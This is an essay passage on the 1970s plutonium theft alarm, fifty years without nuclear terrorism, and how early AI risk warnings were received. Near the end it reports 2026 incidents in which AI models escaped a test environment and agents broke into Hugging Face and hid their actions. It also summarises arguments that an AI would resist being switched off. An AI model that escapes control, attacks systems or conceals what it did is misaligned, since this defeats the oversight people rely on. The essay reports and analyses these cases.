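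The immediate cause of the change in policy on plutonium fuel was the fear that more governments would get the bomb. In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. India did not need to steal the plutonium, because it separated it in its own reprocessing plant. Over the next two years France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and West Germany agreed to sell one to Brazil. The American government was in a poor position to object, because it was about to license the same technology at home.

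This also fit Carter's own interests. *Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981* describes him as wanting to halt the strategic arms race and says he "changed the tenor of the debate" about the spread of nuclear weapons. But he could not dictate to other countries. *At the Crossroads of the Plutonium Economy*, a law journal article of the 1970s, noted that the United States had influence as a major supplier of uranium, but that limiting trade might damage foreign relations and even undermine its efforts to prevent proliferation. By giving up plutonium at home, the United States could set an example without restricting trade, but France, Britain and Japan continued reprocessing.

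The alarm about theft did affect this decision, by delaying the NRC's ruling on recycling. The AEC had recommended recycling in 1974, and the NRC finished its favourable health and safety study in August 1976, but the safeguards supplement was still incomplete when Carter spoke eight months later. If safeguards had not been in dispute, the NRC might have approved recycling before Ford and Carter acted, and the industry would then have been harder to stop. This is a guess about what the commissioners would have done, and lawsuits could have held up the industry anyway.

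Poor economics probably explains why the industry did not come back. Recycling could never have saved much, and demand for fuel fell short of the forecasts as utilities stopped ordering reactors. Walker and Wellock note that by 1986 utilities had ordered no new plants since 1978. President Reagan lifted the ban on commercial reprocessing in 1981, but no company went ahead, and the Barnwell plant closed without ever reprocessing commercial fuel. Investors may also have feared that a later president would change the policy again. The cost of guards is unlikely to have been decisive if the NRC staff's estimate of 0.2 percent was even roughly right.

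Both fears concerned plutonium, so they are hard to separate completely. Without reprocessing there would be no large stock of separated plutonium for either a government or a thief to take. Carter's decision was chiefly about governments, but it also removed most of the future danger that Taylor had described. It did nothing about the highly enriched uranium that private plants already held, and the country still depended on the guards, searches and clearances to protect that.

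## What fifty years without a nuclear terrorist attack show

Terrorists have never set off a nuclear bomb, and there is no public evidence that any group came close to building one. This counts against the alarm of the 1970s, but it is a limited test because the United States never built the plutonium industry that Taylor worried about. Other events did test parts of his warning. France, Britain and Japan went on separating plutonium, and the Soviet Union broke up with nuclear weapons and material spread across its territory. By the 1990s, some terrorists also clearly wanted to kill as many people as they could.

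### Forecasts that failed

The political scientist John Mueller thinks fear of nuclear terrorism has been badly inflated since the start of the atomic age. His chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, begins with Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, who said in 1946 that three or four men with smuggled bomb parts could "destroy New York". In the 1970s Taylor said once that it was already too late to prevent "a few bombs, here and there, now and then", and another time that it would be too late in ten or fifteen years.

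Later forecasts fared no better:

- In 1995 Graham Allison, a Harvard professor and former Pentagon official, expected nuclear terrorism against American targets before the end of the decade unless governments took determined action.
- In 2003 John Negroponte, the US ambassador to the United Nations, saw "a high probability" that al-Qaeda would attempt an attack with a nuclear or other weapon of mass destruction within two years.
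- In 2004 Allison wrote that, on the current path, a nuclear terrorist attack on America within ten years was more likely than not.
- In 2008 two out of five Americans told the Harris Poll that terrorists would probably explode a nuclear bomb in an American city within five years, as Jenkins reported that September.

Allison (2018), in *Nuclear Terrorism: Did We Beat the Odds or Change Them?*, reviewed his own record. He had bet $51 against his colleagues' $49 that a nuclear terrorist attack would happen by the end of 2014, and was glad to lose. He recalled predicting an attack "somewhere in the world", although the sentence Mueller quotes from Allison's 2004 book is about America. He then gave odds of at least 51 percent for an attack anywhere by the end of 2024, but none happened.

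Allison's forecasts of 1995 and 2004 assumed that governments would not do much more, but they did a good deal. His 2018 forecast is a fairer test because it took those efforts into account. But he put the odds only slightly above even, so one miss is weak evidence that he was wrong.

### Stolen material after the Soviet collapse

According to Allison, the Soviet Union left 22,000 short-range nuclear weapons in 14 of its 15 successor states, and another 3,200 long-range weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. In December 1991 Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, said that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of their stockpile, as many as 250 weapons could be missing. With American money and help, Russia took back the short-range weapons, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the long-range ones. Twenty-five years later, nobody had found a loose weapon.

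Some of the material for making weapons did escape official control. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a database of such incidents dating back to 1993. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), most seizures of nuclear material that could be used in a weapon involved grams. A few involved kilograms, the latest in 1994. So Taylor was right that people could steal such material, though the worst known cases came from a collapsing state, not an American plant.

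He and others had also feared there would be buyers, and Clarence Larson, the former AEC commissioner, had expected a fast-growing black market. According to Mueller, all the known thefts of highly enriched uranium together yielded much less than a crude bomb needs. None of the thieves had a connection to al-Qaeda or a buyer waiting, and the police caught nearly all of them while they were trying to sell. The analyst Robin Frost, whom Mueller quotes, found no real demand "except where the buyers were government agents running a sting".

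This supports the sceptics of the 1970s, who thought a thief would have trouble finding a customer. But seizures show only the sales that failed, and the agency doesn't know how many succeeded. It thinks most traffickers are opportunists with few resources and little technical skill. A few cases in the past decade looked better organized and involved people who had trafficked before.

### Terrorists who wanted many people dead

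By the mid-1990s, Jenkins's expectation that terrorists would limit their killing was getting hard to defend. Islamic militants bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, and in 1995 the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Bruce Hoffman, whom Jenkins had mentored at RAND, argued from these attacks that religious terrorists were replacing groups with nationalist or political aims. Miller quotes Hoffman's prediction of "an even bloodier and more destructive era". People who believed that God approved of the killing and were ready to die had less reason to worry about losing sympathizers.

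The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. In 1979 Jenkins had foreseen attacks that would occasionally kill several hundred. In 2006 he rewrote his maxim to say that many terrorists, though not all, now wanted "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". In RAND's *Nuclear Terror* (2007), a newspaper commentary, he dated the change to the 1980s and said the old restraints had never been universal or fixed. He had warned in the 1970s that they might not last.

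Jenkins was right that terrorists would not use a nuclear bomb, but after 2001 his original reason no longer applied to the most dangerous groups. His later work relies much more on what terrorists can do.

Aum is also a problem for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which in 1977 took comfort in believing that the people most willing to kill on a huge scale were usually the least able to. Aum was willing, and it appears to have spent about $30 million on making nerve gas, according to research by Anne Stenersen that Mueller cites. OTA's "usually" allowed for exceptions, but a single rich one could be enough for a disaster.

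Hoffman's prediction came true in 2001, but attacks did not keep growing deadlier at the same pace. Jenkins estimated in 2008 that terrorism had become ten times deadlier about every fifteen years. At that rate, an attack would have killed tens of thousands of people around 2016. The Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, one of the worst since 2001, killed over a thousand people.

The expected form of nuclear terrorism also changed. Analysts in the 1970s extrapolated from the hostage-takings of the time and imagined a group holding a city to ransom. Later analysts feared an attack without warning. A group that only wants to kill avoids the bargaining problems that made extortion look impractical to Jenkins and OTA, but it still has to get a bomb.

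### How close al-Qaeda came

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission stated that al-Qaeda had been trying to get nuclear weapons for at least ten years. In Mueller's view, the only substantial evidence it gave was a story that swindlers had cheated aides of Osama bin Laden who tried to buy uranium in Sudan in about 1993. The story apparently came from a defector who had stolen $110,000 from al-Qaeda. The journalist Lawrence Wright later reported that the supposed buyer and a Sudanese intelligence agent both said the episode never happened.

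Mueller also cites evidence that al-Qaeda made little effort to get nuclear weapons in the 1990s, when it had a fairly safe base in Afghanistan. Some members wanted weapons of mass destruction, but several sources say bin Laden refused to pay for them. According to files on a captured computer, the group set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for such research, apparently none of it nuclear. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the 2001 attacks, reportedly said the nuclear work never went beyond searching the internet. American specialists who examined what al-Qaeda left behind found a document describing publicly available ideas about nuclear fuel and weapons, but no bomb material.

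Other evidence suggests that al-Qaeda had a stronger interest in nuclear weapons. Bin Laden talked with Pakistani nuclear scientists in 2001, though they did not know how to build a bomb. In 2003 al-Qaeda leaders reportedly approved the purchase of three nuclear devices if a Pakistani expert confirmed they were real. The US government never identified the expert. The physicist David Albright takes the program more seriously than Mueller does, and thinks the invasion of Afghanistan "nipped in the bud" whatever al-Qaeda had started.

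Jenkins wrote in 2008 that bin Laden wanted a bomb and would probably use one, but that there was no evidence al-Qaeda knew how to build one even if it had the material. That seems about right, since there is a lot of evidence that the group's leaders liked the idea and very little that they worked hard at it. The small budget predates the invasion of Afghanistan, so the invasion can't explain it, though a longer stay there might have given the group time to become more serious.

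There is less evidence that the Islamic State, which came later, was interested in nuclear terrorism. Belgian police found that members involved in the group's 2015 attacks had surveillance footage of a nuclear research facility. Allison calls this "suggestive", and it is hard to conclude more from it.

### What fifty quiet years can rule out

Suppose that the chance of a successful nuclear attack is the same every year, and call it *p*. The chance of getting through one year without an attack is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through fifty is (1 − *p*)^50. The table also gives the result for 25 years, for readers who think the danger became serious only around 2001:

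| Chance of an attack each year | Chance of 25 quiet years | Chance of 50 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 61% |
| 5% | 28% | 8% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.5% |

A constant 10 percent annual chance of a nuclear terrorist attack is very hard to believe, because it would have left only about a one in 200 chance of fifty years without one. A constant 5 percent looks doubtful. Statisticians often reject an assumption if it gives the observed outcome less than a 5 percent chance, and that standard rules out anything above about 6 percent a year.

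The calculation is almost no help in choosing between the lower estimates. Fifty years without an attack would be almost certain if the yearly chance were one in a million, and still more likely than not if it were 1 percent. That record therefore favours the one-in-a-million estimate by less than two to one. The difference matters a lot for the future, because a 1 percent yearly chance means a 39 percent chance of an attack in the next fifty years.

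Allison works through similar figures, which he credits to the investor Warren Buffett, whose companies refused to insure against nuclear terrorism. Allison's own forecast of a 51 percent chance of an attack in a decade comes to about 7 percent a year. He compares it to a slightly weighted coin and says that it would take "a lifetime" of decades without an attack to prove him wrong. By the usual statistical standard it would take about five decades, but shorter periods also provide some evidence. At his odds, two decades in a row without an attack had a 24 percent chance, while someone who thought an attack almost impossible would have put the chance at nearly 100 percent. The twenty years to 2024 therefore favour the sceptic's view by about four to one.

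#### Good safeguards or absent attackers

The yearly chance has two parts, how often somebody makes a serious attempt and how often an attempt succeeds. Take two imaginary worlds:

- In one, a capable group tries every year, and the safeguards and the police stop 99 attempts out of 100.
- In the other, safeguards are poor and half of all attempts succeed, but a group tries only about once in fifty years.

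Both worlds have a 1 percent chance of an attack each year, so both have a 61 percent chance of going fifty years without one. The absence of attacks alone therefore cannot show which world we live in. Cutting the budget for guards would be reckless in the first world. In the second, the guards do very little, though they might be the only thing that would stop the one group that tries.

Failed attempts are more informative. The first world should have had about fifty of them, and the second none or one. The public record has very few, so the real world looks more like the second. But governments keep some plots secret, and the police may arrest a group before anyone learns of its nuclear plans. Good safeguards can also deter people from trying at all, which can leave the same record as a lack of interest.

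Assuming a constant yearly chance of an attack is also unrealistic. The danger may have been high in the early 1990s, when Russian controls were weak, and low at other times. Even if the chance had been 10 percent a year for five years, that period would still have ended without an attack 59 percent of the time.

### Protection, luck or lack of interest

#### The case that protection worked

Allison thinks governments made an attack less likely. In 1991, 52 countries had nuclear material usable in weapons. The number was 38 by 2009 and 24 by 2016, when the last of President Obama's four Nuclear Security Summits was held. Since 2004, more than fifty civilian research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium had closed or switched to fuel that can't be used in a bomb.

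His best example is Ukraine. In 2010 it still had enough material for 15 bombs, at sites that included Sevastopol and Kharkov. By 2012 it had given up all of it. Two years later Russia took Crimea, where Sevastopol is, and armed groups seized government buildings in the east. Nobody can say whether one of those groups would have taken the material, but removing it meant that they couldn't, which is what Willrich and Taylor had recommended.

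Allison also credits the campaign that killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders. He is less sure why no attack of any kind had killed more than 100 people in the United States since 2001, even though motives had multiplied, weapons were easy to get and targets were everywhere. His best guess is that terrorists were bad at organizing complicated operations. If so, their incompetence partly explains the success he credits to governments.

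Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security, usually sides with Allison. In 2019 he, Nickolas Roth and William Tobey wrote for Harvard's Belfer Center that the risk would probably grow if improvements in security did not keep pace with the threats. They had in mind drones, cyberattacks and growing stocks in unstable regions.

Some evidence also suggests that luck played a part. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites an armed break-in at a South African nuclear facility in 2007 and a break-in at a maximum-security American site by protesters led by an unarmed 82-year-old nun. The intruders got into well-guarded places, but as far as anybody knows, none took bomb material.

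#### The case that the fear was inflated

Mueller argues that terrorists looked into nuclear weapons and gave up because it was too hard. He and Bunn agree that a state would be very unlikely to give terrorists a bomb, since others might trace it back to the state and the terrorists might use it against the state itself. In Mueller's account, a group that stole material would fail if any stage of its plan went wrong. It would need corrupt insiders who stayed loyal, skilled people who could disappear from their normal lives without arousing suspicion, months of secret work during a manhunt, and a way to get the bomb into the target country.

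This reasoning is sound, but the result depends on the odds one assumes for each step. If a plan has ten steps and each has an even chance of success, about one plan in a thousand will work. If each step has an 80 percent chance, about one in nine will. A group that manages the first few steps is also probably better than average at the rest, so the steps are not independent.

Mueller also quotes weapons experts who are more sceptical than the 1987 paper that Taylor signed. Two physicists at a Swiss government laboratory, Christoph Wirz and Emmanuel Egger, concluded that building a bomb "could hardly be accomplished by a subnational group". Stephen Younger, a former head of weapons research at Los Alamos, called the idea "far-fetched at best" for isolated terrorists with unreliable electricity and few tools. Those conditions are more likely in a hideout in Afghanistan than in a rented workshop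 in a rich country. Jenkins remembered a similar split in the 1970s, when bomb designers tended to think terrorists could make a bomb, while the people who built bombs tended to doubt it.

Allison answered Mueller in 2009, in a piece published by the Belfer Center, by noting that nearly all officials, intelligence analysts and presidential candidates agreed about the danger. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, had said that the thought of terrorists with a nuclear weapon kept every senior leader awake. Their agreement is weak evidence, because officials have secret information but also read the same warnings as everyone else, and nobody wants to be the one who dismissed a threat that turned out to be real.

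In *Fear and Nuclear Terrorism*, Weiss (2015) complains instead that talk of terrorists takes attention away from nuclear war between states. Such a war would do far more damage, and it has come close to happening in the Cuban Missile Crisis and other confrontations. Weiss calls the evidence that any terrorist group worked "seriously" towards getting a nuclear weapon "virtually nonexistent". That claim depends on what counts as serious, since al-Qaeda did have an interest in getting one. He also grants that the lack of evidence is not itself evidence that no group made a serious effort.

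#### Jenkins against Lauder

By 2008, Jenkins had distinguished nuclear terrorism, which had never happened, from nuclear terror, the widespread fear of it. In his book of that year, according to *Terror In Extremis*, a review in The National Interest, he called al-Qaeda "the world's first terrorist nuclear power" even though it had no known bomb. He considered an attack a "long-shot possibility" but more likely than in 1975, and still wanted governments to secure their weapons and remove highly enriched uranium from research reactors. The reviewer accepted that an attack on an American city was very unlikely in the next year or two, but asked about the next ten or fifteen. The question is fair, since even a 1 percent chance each year comes to 14 percent over fifteen years.

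In *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (Jenkins and Lauder, 2016), Jenkins argued that the threat was overblown and that officials should treat it as a smaller part of the danger from states. He thought that keeping more states from getting the bomb and securing existing weapons and material would largely deal with the terrorist threat too. John Lauder, who had run the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, argued that the threat was growing and that governments should hedge against it now. Henry Sokolski, who introduced the two papers, thought neither man was wrong and that the hard part was deciding how much weight to give each view.

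The 1970s offer some support for Jenkins. President Carter deferred reprocessing mainly out of concern about other governments, but this also removed most of the danger that Taylor had described. Lauder's position requires only a modest probability of attack, because the damage could be so great. In 2003 Bunn and two colleagues roughly estimated that a bomb somewhat smaller than the one dropped on Hiroshima could kill half a million people at New York's Grand Central Station on a workday. That works out to an average of 5,000 deaths a year if the yearly chance of such an attack is 1 percent, but only half a death if it is one in a million. Estimates this far apart lead to very different budgets, and fifty years without an attack do little to show which is closer to the truth.

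#### What the fear cost

Sokolski quotes a rule from Cheney, by then vice president, that even a 1 percent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon called for the same response as a certainty. Treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty overstates the expected harm a hundredfold, and the rule ignores any drawbacks the response might have.

Mueller considers the Iraq War of 2003 the main example. Its supporters justified it largely as keeping Saddam Hussein from building nuclear and other weapons and passing some to terrorists. The weapons did not exist, and well over 100,000 people died. Jenkins argued that frightened people give up freedom for security and that constant talk of nuclear terror invites terrorists to "think nuclear". Ayres had expected in 1975 that a theft of plutonium would endanger civil liberties, but Jenkins thought fear alone was enough to do so.

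Blaming Taylor for the war would be unfair. He wanted guards, searches and secure containers, which cost little compared with a war and would be useful even if the threat was small. The expensive mistakes came from fear of what a hostile state might give terrorists, though even Bunn thinks such a transfer very unlikely.

### The danger in 2025 and 2026

The IAEA's database contained 4,626 incidents by the end of 2025. Of these, 359, or nearly 8 percent, probably involved trafficking or malicious use. Another 68 percent probably did not, and for the rest it was unclear. About 14 percent of all incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. The others mostly involved radioactive sources from industry and medicine, or contaminated scrap, neither of which can be used to make a nuclear bomb. Since 2007 the annual number of incidents has stayed at around 180, and incidents with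 nuclear material have declined over the long term. For 2024, the IAEA (2025) listed 147 incidents, three of them probably linked to trafficking or malicious use.

These figures give little evidence of a growing black market in bomb material. But they depend on what 145 governments choose to report, and a rise in the total can come from better detection as well as more crime.

There is still plenty of nuclear material to steal. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), 22 countries have hundreds of tons of uranium and plutonium between them. Roecker (2025), in *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment*, also counts 22 countries with weapons-usable material. He works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that scores countries on nuclear security. In its latest index, conditions in the countries with the most responsibility for such material got worse for the first time.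 Stocks of separated plutonium had grown, governments were disclosing less, and violence and instability had increased.

Roecker thinks attention to the subject is at its lowest in decades. Stephen Flynn, who led a National Academies study of nuclear terrorism, told Northeastern University something similar and added that the people with the relevant skills were aging. Both men work on the problem and want others to take it more seriously, but some evidence supports them. American and Russian cooperation on securing material largely stopped after 2014. Senator Dianne Feinstein said that earlier cuts in US funding had also delayed the conversion of research reactors by five years, to 2035.

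The new attackers Roecker points to are "accelerationists", extremists who want to hasten society's collapse. He says that members of one such group, the Atomwaffen Division, planned to destroy the Turkey Point nuclear power plant in Florida. Ethan Melzer, an American soldier who followed another group, passed on secret details of a base in Turkey that reportedly houses US nuclear weapons, and was sentenced to 45 years in 2023. Roecker also worries that artificial intelligence could help an attacker learn more quickly how to build a bomb.

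His cases concern sabotage and an attack on soldiers, and none involved stealing material to make a bomb. The people in them resemble the isolated fanatics OTA described in 1977. But Melzer joined the army to serve his group's aims, the kind of infiltration that worried the auditors of the 1970s.

### Plutonium for private companies again

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to stop diluting and burying most of its surplus weapons plutonium and to look for ways to use it as fuel. That month he also ordered the NRC to simplify reactor licensing. The department asked for applications in October and chose five companies: Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Seeks to Transform Surplus Plutonium into Nuclear Fuel* (2026), negotiations over nearly 20 metric tons began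 on 27 May 2026.

OTA estimated that all the private plants in the country together held less than one ton of plutonium in the mid-1970s. The new program could therefore give private companies about twenty times what they had when Taylor and Willrich raised the alarm, though only about a quarter of what the NRC's staff had once expected by 2000.

Opponents of the transfer have revived the theft argument. NOTUS reported that in September 2025 three Democrats in Congress, Ed Markey, John Garamendi and Don Beyer, wrote that the transfer would increase the risk of proliferation, "including to rogue states or terrorists". *U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer* (Clarke, 2026) adds that they cited Ford's and Carter's policies and saw a contradiction in discouraging reprocessing abroad while doing it at home. CSIS's *Pitting Nuclear Modernization Against Powering AI* lists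 theft "for a crude atomic device" among the objections. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, was more concerned that other countries would copy the technology, and that a less independent NRC might approve reactors with safety and security flaws.

The department replies that the companies must submit detailed plans for security, transport and storage, and that the work will be under binding safeguards, continuous monitoring and independent oversight. Plants with weak security in the 1970s often complied with their rules too, so security will depend largely on how demanding the requirements are and whether anyone tests them against a realistic attack.

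This plutonium, unlike most of the plutonium in the GESMO debate, already exists and must be guarded either way. The program would add risk by moving it to more sites, whereas the National Academies call consolidating material at fewer sites one of the most effective ways to reduce the risk of theft. Opponents can also cite thefts during transport, which Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) puts at nearly 70 percent of thefts in the past decade. But most of those thefts involved industrial or medical sources, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk to an armed convoy of plutonium.

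The outcome may again depend on cost. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that the first Trump administration cancelled a plant in South Carolina, meant to turn surplus plutonium into fuel, after its estimated cost reached nearly $48 billion. This time the companies have to pay for their own plants. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists thinks it makes "no sense" that a private firm could manage such a project, and would rather bury the plutonium deep underground.

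## How early warnings about AI were received by comparison

The first serious warnings about AI came a few years before Taylor's about plutonium. Among early warnings, meaning those made before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the best known came from Norbert Wiener in 1960, I. J. Good in 1965, Bill Joy in 2000, Nick Bostrom in 2014 and the signers of an open letter in 2015.

Few published works compare these warnings with the nuclear theft alarm. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the race to build the first bomb, the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control, arms treaties, the International Atomic Energy Agency and reactor safety. Hatz describes none of them as a study of the 1970s fear of theft, so a comparison has to start from what people wrote at the time.

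### Who warned

Wiener was a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He gave his warning in a lecture to American scientists in December 1959, and the journal *Science* published it the next May. Good was a British mathematician with research posts at Oxford. Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company he had co-founded. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote the book *Superintelligence*.

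Newspapers and other scholars took all four seriously, but none had quite the standing of Taylor, who had designed the kind of weapon he was warning about. Wiener's main example was a program that learned to play checkers, written by Arthur Samuel of IBM, who thought Wiener was wrong. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, called himself "a generalist" on the subject. He resembles Taylor most in being troubled by his own work, since he feared he was making tools that would help others build "the technology that may replace our species".

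Good is harder to describe as someone who warned about AI. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the concept to his 1965 paper, which opens by saying that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that writers who quote the sentence often leave out the condition. Taylor also wanted the benefits of a dangerous technology, but he spent years working on how to control it.

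The open letter of January 2015 drew in more of the people who built AI. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the first 70 or so signers included the three founders of DeepMind, the president of the main association of AI researchers, and Stuart Russell, a leading professor at Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists 11,251 signatures. But the letter was mild enough that an engineer could sign it without sharing Bostrom's fears. It called for research on how to get the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

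After ChatGPT's release, the warnings became blunter and came from more senior people. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. That September, during a series of calls for a slowdown, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned of grave danger, ABC News reported in *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026).

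The nuclear industry of the 1970s had no obvious equivalent to the AI company leaders who warned about their own technology. The insiders who worried about nuclear theft were mostly scientists, regulators and former officials, and they did not run the companies that would have sold the plutonium.

### What the warners could show

Other people could check much of Taylor's case. People already knew roughly what an atomic bomb would do to a city, and GAO's auditors could go and test the locks.

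The AI warnings rested on much less. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, could point to one real machine. The checkers program studied the record of its past games and changed how much weight it gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat the man who had programmed it. From there Wiener argued roughly as follows:

1. A machine that learns will find strategies its makers did not foresee.
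2. It will work faster than people can follow.
3. People may therefore understand what it is doing only when it is too late to stop it.
4. So they had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they give it is the one they really want.

He gave the example of an automatic bottle factory that is told to produce as much as possible and bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles. He also imagined a machine that learned to fight nuclear war from war games. If the games' rules for winning did not match what the country actually wanted, the machine might win under those rules even if the nation was destroyed. The checkers program is good evidence for the first step of his argument, at least within a board game, but the rest was reasoning about machines that did not exist.

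Good's argument relied on reasoning rather than on any existing machine. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom later argued that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it a reason to gather resources and keep people from switching it off.

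Joy relied on a forecast that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for a machine as intelligent as a person. He was equally worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He thought the products of all three technologies might copy themselves, whereas "a bomb is blown up only once".

No auditor could have tested the warnings about AI in 1960 or 2000. The plutonium industry that alarmed people in 1974 was also mostly still planned, but the plans were for more plants of a known kind. A sceptic could reasonably answer the AI warnings by saying that nobody knew how to build the kind of AI they described, whereas people already knew how to build a nuclear bomb.

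By 2026 there were actual incidents to examine. In August OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and reached the open internet. According to ABC News, about 700 AI agents then broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, and tried to hide what they had done. The outside research groups METR and Redwood Research wrote reports on the incident. Anthropic and Meta disclosed other attacks by their systems.

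These reports are the nearest AI equivalent of GAO's visits to the plants, and they have a similar limit. GAO could show that a plant's fence was weak, but not that anyone planned to break in. The AI incidents show that agents can get past human control and try to hide it, but in each case the developers had deliberately removed safeguards to test what the models could do. Analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed about what to infer. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology feared that vague instructions might next lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals. Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, thought the publicity about extinction was out of proportion to its likelihood.

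### Who answered

#### Samuel and the genie

Samuel replied to Wiener in Science four months later. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have belong to the programmer or follow from the programmer's rules. Newspapers reported both Wiener's warning and the reassurance. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 page headlined "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World".

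Samuel was right that his own program had no wishes, but he missed much of Wiener's point. The bottle factory could ruin its owner without a will of its own, just by following its instructions, which is exactly what Samuel said machines do. He did not change his mind, and much later he wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation" in comments on another of Wiener's papers, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*.

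Burck (1964) weighed the same fear in *Will the computer outwit man?*, written for the business readers of Fortune. Samuel told him that building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck estimated that the copy would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents for each brain cell and 1 cent for each connection.

The sum is wrong. Burck's own figures were 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which gives

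10 billion × $0.05 + 10 billion × 100 × $0.01 = $10.5 billion.

The printed figure is about 100 million times too large. Even if every cell had 10,000 connections, the highest number Samuel mentions, the total cost would be about $1 trillion. The error shows that reassuring numbers need checking as much as frightening ones, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have built such a machine in 1964, since Samuel's better argument was that nobody knew how the brain's connections worked.

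The researchers in Burck's article who expected the most from computers do not seem to have been afraid of them. Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky thought machines would in many ways be smarter than people within thirty years. Enthusiasts who promised too much too soon made it easier to dismiss the warnings as well.

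#### Joy's critics

Joy's essay got a great deal of attention, which Kurzweil (2000), the inventor whose forecasts had first frightened Joy, attributed to Joy's credibility. Kurzweil agreed that the technologies were coming, called them inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight. The Register (2000) called the essay a landmark but complained that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on one passage that Joy quoted from the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski. The press had also repeated Willrich and Taylor's most striking line without the argument around it.

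In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid of Berkeley compared Joy's warning with earlier predictions about nuclear power. They recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists foresaw an apocalypse. They argued that both groups had overlooked society, and that protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties against the spread of weapons then slowed nuclear power "to a crawl". They expected similar forces to act on robots and genetic engineering.

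They also expected robots to stay harmless because robots could not really learn, and they thought computer science was about as far as ever from matching the language and common sense of a five-year-old. Recent chatbots have badly weakened this argument. The argument about society has held up better, since the guards, exit searches and clearances of the 1970s are a fair example of people reacting to a warning.

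Brown and Duguid added that a good warning may prevent the thing it predicts, making the person who gave it look foolish afterwards. They thought this had happened to Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation, and to H. G. Wells. Their point is a useful caution against mocking old forecasts, but a warner can also use it to excuse a false alarm, because a false alarm and a successful warning both end with nothing happening. They were less fair in complaining that Joy had given little thought to how people should respond, since he had spent several pages on it.

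#### Overpopulation on Mars

The most quoted reply to the warnings of Bostrom's generation came from Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu. He told a conference that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars (Stacey Higginbotham, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, 2016). "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" he added in a written answer (*Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*). In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he spoke for "those of us shipping AI technology" and said he saw no realistic path from their work to the danger. He thought job losses deserved more attention.

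Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, took a milder view. According to a forum discussion, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he thought human-level AI was not near but would raise important issues once it was. He thought people should discuss the danger but not act on it yet, partly because the public already overestimated it.

The AEC had answered its critics by conceding that safeguards had to improve before plutonium recycling began and promising that they would. Its opponents thought the promise empty, but they could hold the commission to it. Ng's answer included no such commitment, because he did not say what development in AI would count as landing on Mars.

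He accurately described the AI systems of 2016, which threatened nobody's survival. His comparison is weaker in assuming that people would have plenty of notice before AI became dangerous. A colony on Mars would take many decades to fill up, and everyone could watch it happen, but ten years after his remark the heads of leading AI companies were asking for a slowdown.

### Suspicions about motive and publicity

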